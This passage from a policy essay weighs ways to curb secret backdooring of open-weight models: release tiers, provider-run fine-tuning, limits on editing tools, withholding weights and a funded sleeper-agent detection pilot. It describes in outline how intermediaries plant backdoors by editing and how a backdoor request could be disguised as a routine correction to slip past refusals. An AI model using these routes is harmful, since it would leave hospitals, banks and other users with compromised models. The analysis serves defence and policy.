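Tiers based on dangerous abilities would do little to prevent secret alteration. The bank's loan model can't design a virus, so it would go in the most open tier, and an intermediary could plant the backdoor as easily as before. China's draft export controls have the same gap. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion weights, or a place among the world's top ten models. The Qwen model in which ProjectDiscovery hid its backdoor has less than 1/250 as many weights as the second threshold.

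Özcan and colleagues warn that publishing training data and code along with the weights gives attackers more to work with. They may be right about misuse, but withholding the data and code could make secret alteration harder to find, because a hospital could use them to look for poisoned examples or repeat part of the training.

### How much harm does one more release add?

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. R Street's *Model Panic* asks policymakers whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. Withholding one model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from another.

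OpenAI used a test of this kind for gpt-oss. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and concluded that it wasn't "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. They object that this standard shifts as new models are released and that nobody outside OpenAI oversaw the decision. Suppose each new model is 5% more useful to attackers than the best one already available. Every release could pass the test, but after 20 releases the best available model would be about 2.7 times as useful to attackers as the best one at the start. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline.

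The benefits of openness should be tested the same way. Hugging Face gained a great deal from having one capable open model, but if GLM-5.2 hadn't existed, another open model might have worked. The letter makes a strong case for having some capable open models, but that case is weaker for releasing any particular model that would be unusually dangerous.

The comparison is different for secret alteration. Attackers already have thousands of models to alter, so another release adds little to what they can do, but it may increase the number of victims. If a popular release led 100,000 firms to switch from a hosted service to a downloaded model, and one in 1,000 got an altered copy, there would be 100 victims, even if the new model had no dangerous abilities. Better checks on download sites could reduce that number without stopping the release.

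Some of the arguments about misuse therefore don't apply to intermediaries. Amodei's point that nobody can withdraw published weights still applies, because an altered copy can keep circulating after a platform removes it. Testing before release, his preferred remedy, mostly doesn't apply, because tests might find a backdoor that the developer's employee planted but not one that an uploader adds a month later.

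His objection to bans on business use is also weaker here. Such bans don't stop attackers from misusing a model, but they could protect legitimate businesses from installing one that has been secretly altered. Banning every Chinese model would still be a crude way to do this, because it would block genuine copies of Qwen along with altered ones and would let through an altered American model.

### Editing through a provider's service

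A provider that sells fine-tuning can screen the customer's examples, test the private variant it trains on them and record who requested it. If someone later discovers a backdoor, the provider can switch off the variant for everyone at once. A provider can't do this if people can download the weights.

The provider can also monitor how people use the edited model. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned and reported the accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, argues that firms that provide access to models are often in the best position to act.

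Provider-run editing would stop an intermediary from downloading a model, altering it and uploading it under a similar name. A customer's employee could still include poisoned examples in an upload, since screening can miss them. But the provider would log which account sent the examples, which would help an investigator.

Customers of fine-tuning services give up a lot of control over the model. A hospital generally can't apply a ROME edit, remove a suspected backdoor with Patcher, or use Astra to repair particular weights. A clinic that can't send its patients' notes to another company can't use these services at all.

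The hospital also can't check whether the provider made only the requested change, because it has no file to compare with a signed checksum. It could ask the model the same 299 questions every morning and look for changed answers. This would probably reveal a new version that behaved differently across many subjects, but not a backdoor with a rare trigger. The hospital has to trust the provider unless an independent auditor inspects the provider's weights and confirms that the provider uses them to answer the hospital's questions.

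A provider can also end the service. OpenAI began offering self-serve fine-tuning in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it. In May 2026 the company announced that it was winding the service down, and it gives 6 January 2027 as the end date for new training jobs. According to the customer notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a discussion on the company's developer forum, only existing active customers can keep training until that date, and their finished models will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

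Suppose the hospital has a model trained this way and finds in February 2027 that it gives a wrong dose. The hospital can put the right dose in the prompt or in a database, but it can't train a correction into the model. When OpenAI retires the base model, the hospital loses the edited version as well. If it kept its training examples, it can use them to train another company's model, but it will have to repeat all its tests.

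A government can interrupt a service even if the provider wants to continue. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most capable models for all foreign nationals. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the company couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, which it announced that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

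Anthropic later restored Fable 5 with updated safeguards, and Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised that any business could run it on its own hardware. The shutdown on 12 June would not have affected a hospital using a downloaded model, but a hospital using Fable 5 would have needed a substitute that night. It also could not have saved an approved earlier version, which good change control requires.

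Contracts can address some of these problems. A hospital could insist on long notice before a shutdown, or on receiving the weights if the provider stops supporting edits. The provider may refuse to hand over the weights, because the hospital, or anyone who stole them from it, could then alter the model.

### Limits on publishing editing tools

A government could instead restrict the software that edits weights, but it is too late to do this for existing methods. ROME has been public since 2022, its central formula fits on one line, and many people have copies of the code. Attackers can also use ordinary fine-tuning, so leaving these tools online adds little risk.

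Restricting editing tools would place a greater burden on honest users. A large developer can write its own editing software, but a hospital with two engineers probably can't. A broad ban could also cover repair methods such as Patcher and BackFlush.

Restricting access also raises free-speech questions under American law. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections. Research papers that explain an editing method in words and equations are more clearly speech, so a ban on publishing them would probably be harder to defend.

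A narrower limit makes more sense for new attacks. Researchers who discover a better way to plant backdoors could warn hosting platforms first and withhold working code until the platforms could test for it. The delay would barely affect honest editors if the code did nothing except plant backdoors. It would also be temporary, which is appropriate because other researchers may undo it by finding the same method.

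General-purpose language models complicate access restrictions, because someone can now ask one to do the editing. The provider of a closed model can train it to refuse requests for backdoors and can log the attempts. But an attacker can describe a backdoor as a routine correction, for example by asking that every application containing a certain phrase be classified as "approved". A provider that refused all such requests would also block many genuine repairs. If open-weight models become as good at editing models as Astra, their users will be able to remove the refusals.

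### Keeping the weights private

The most restrictive option is for the developer to release no weights and sell no edits. Some Chinese developers are moving partly in this direction. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive hacking abilities before release. The draft export controls would not restrict access through websites and APIs, so foreign customers could still use the largest Chinese models but no longer download them.

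Withholding a new model's weights prevents outsiders from altering the model unless someone steals the weights. It doesn't stop the developer's own staff from altering it, and it leaves fewer people able to discover the staff's changes. It also prevents outsiders from repairing the model or adapting it for local use, and it rules out audits that require fine-tuning unless the developer gives the auditors access.

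Alibaba can't recall the millions of copies of Qwen that already exist. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. If Alibaba withholds new weights, a firm that needs to edit its model may stay with an old version. If Alibaba also stops correcting that version, the firm may turn to strangers who offer improved copies. Withholding new weights could therefore expose some firms to more secret alteration, though nobody seems to have measured this.

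A developer that restricts access to a model's weights can release them later, but can't take them back once they are released. This is a good reason for caution with a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but not for withholding a small summariser. For the summariser, a signed original and better checks by platforms would address most of the danger while leaving people free to edit it.

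### Paying for better detection

Governments could also fund security work. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* (a sleeper agent is, roughly, a model with a backdoor) proposes that the United States start with a $250 million pilot. A new AI Security Office, set up by the defence and commerce departments, would pay some teams to attack AI systems and others to defend them.

The attacking teams would try to poison training data and break into leading AI companies, while the defenders would try to detect the poisoning and would advise the companies on security. By day 60 the office would award 14 contracts of $10 million each, plus three of $15 million each for secure computing facilities, for a total of $185 million. The attackers would demonstrate data poisoning on released models by day 180. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a multi-year programme costing billions.

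Miyazono argues that AI companies are too busy competing, and non-profits too small, to solve the problem themselves. He thinks TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in AI, has the right aim but is too small and works too little with the leading companies. His claim that there are no known strategies for detecting or preventing sleeper agents now looks too strong, given Microsoft's scanner results. But the scanner has not been tested on backdoors inserted by editing, and public money could fund those tests.

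The pilot would need some changes to help with intermediaries. It concentrates on leading AI companies and their training data, so it largely doesn't cover a stranger who alters a finished model and uploads it. The office could also classify its tools, which would prevent Hugging Face or a bank from using them. Publishing a scanner would let attackers practise against it, but platforms could keep some of their tests private.

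Funding research doesn't restrict anyone's access to editing, and a government can stop if the research fails. But research offers no protection until it produces something useful, so it can't replace limits on a model that is already dangerous. Özcan and colleagues want more funding for safeguards alongside tiered release. To help detect secret alteration, it would be useful to start by funding a large public collection of models with known edited backdoors, on which anyone could test a scanner. BadEdit takes only minutes to edit a small model, so even thousands of test models should cost far less than one of the $10 million contracts.
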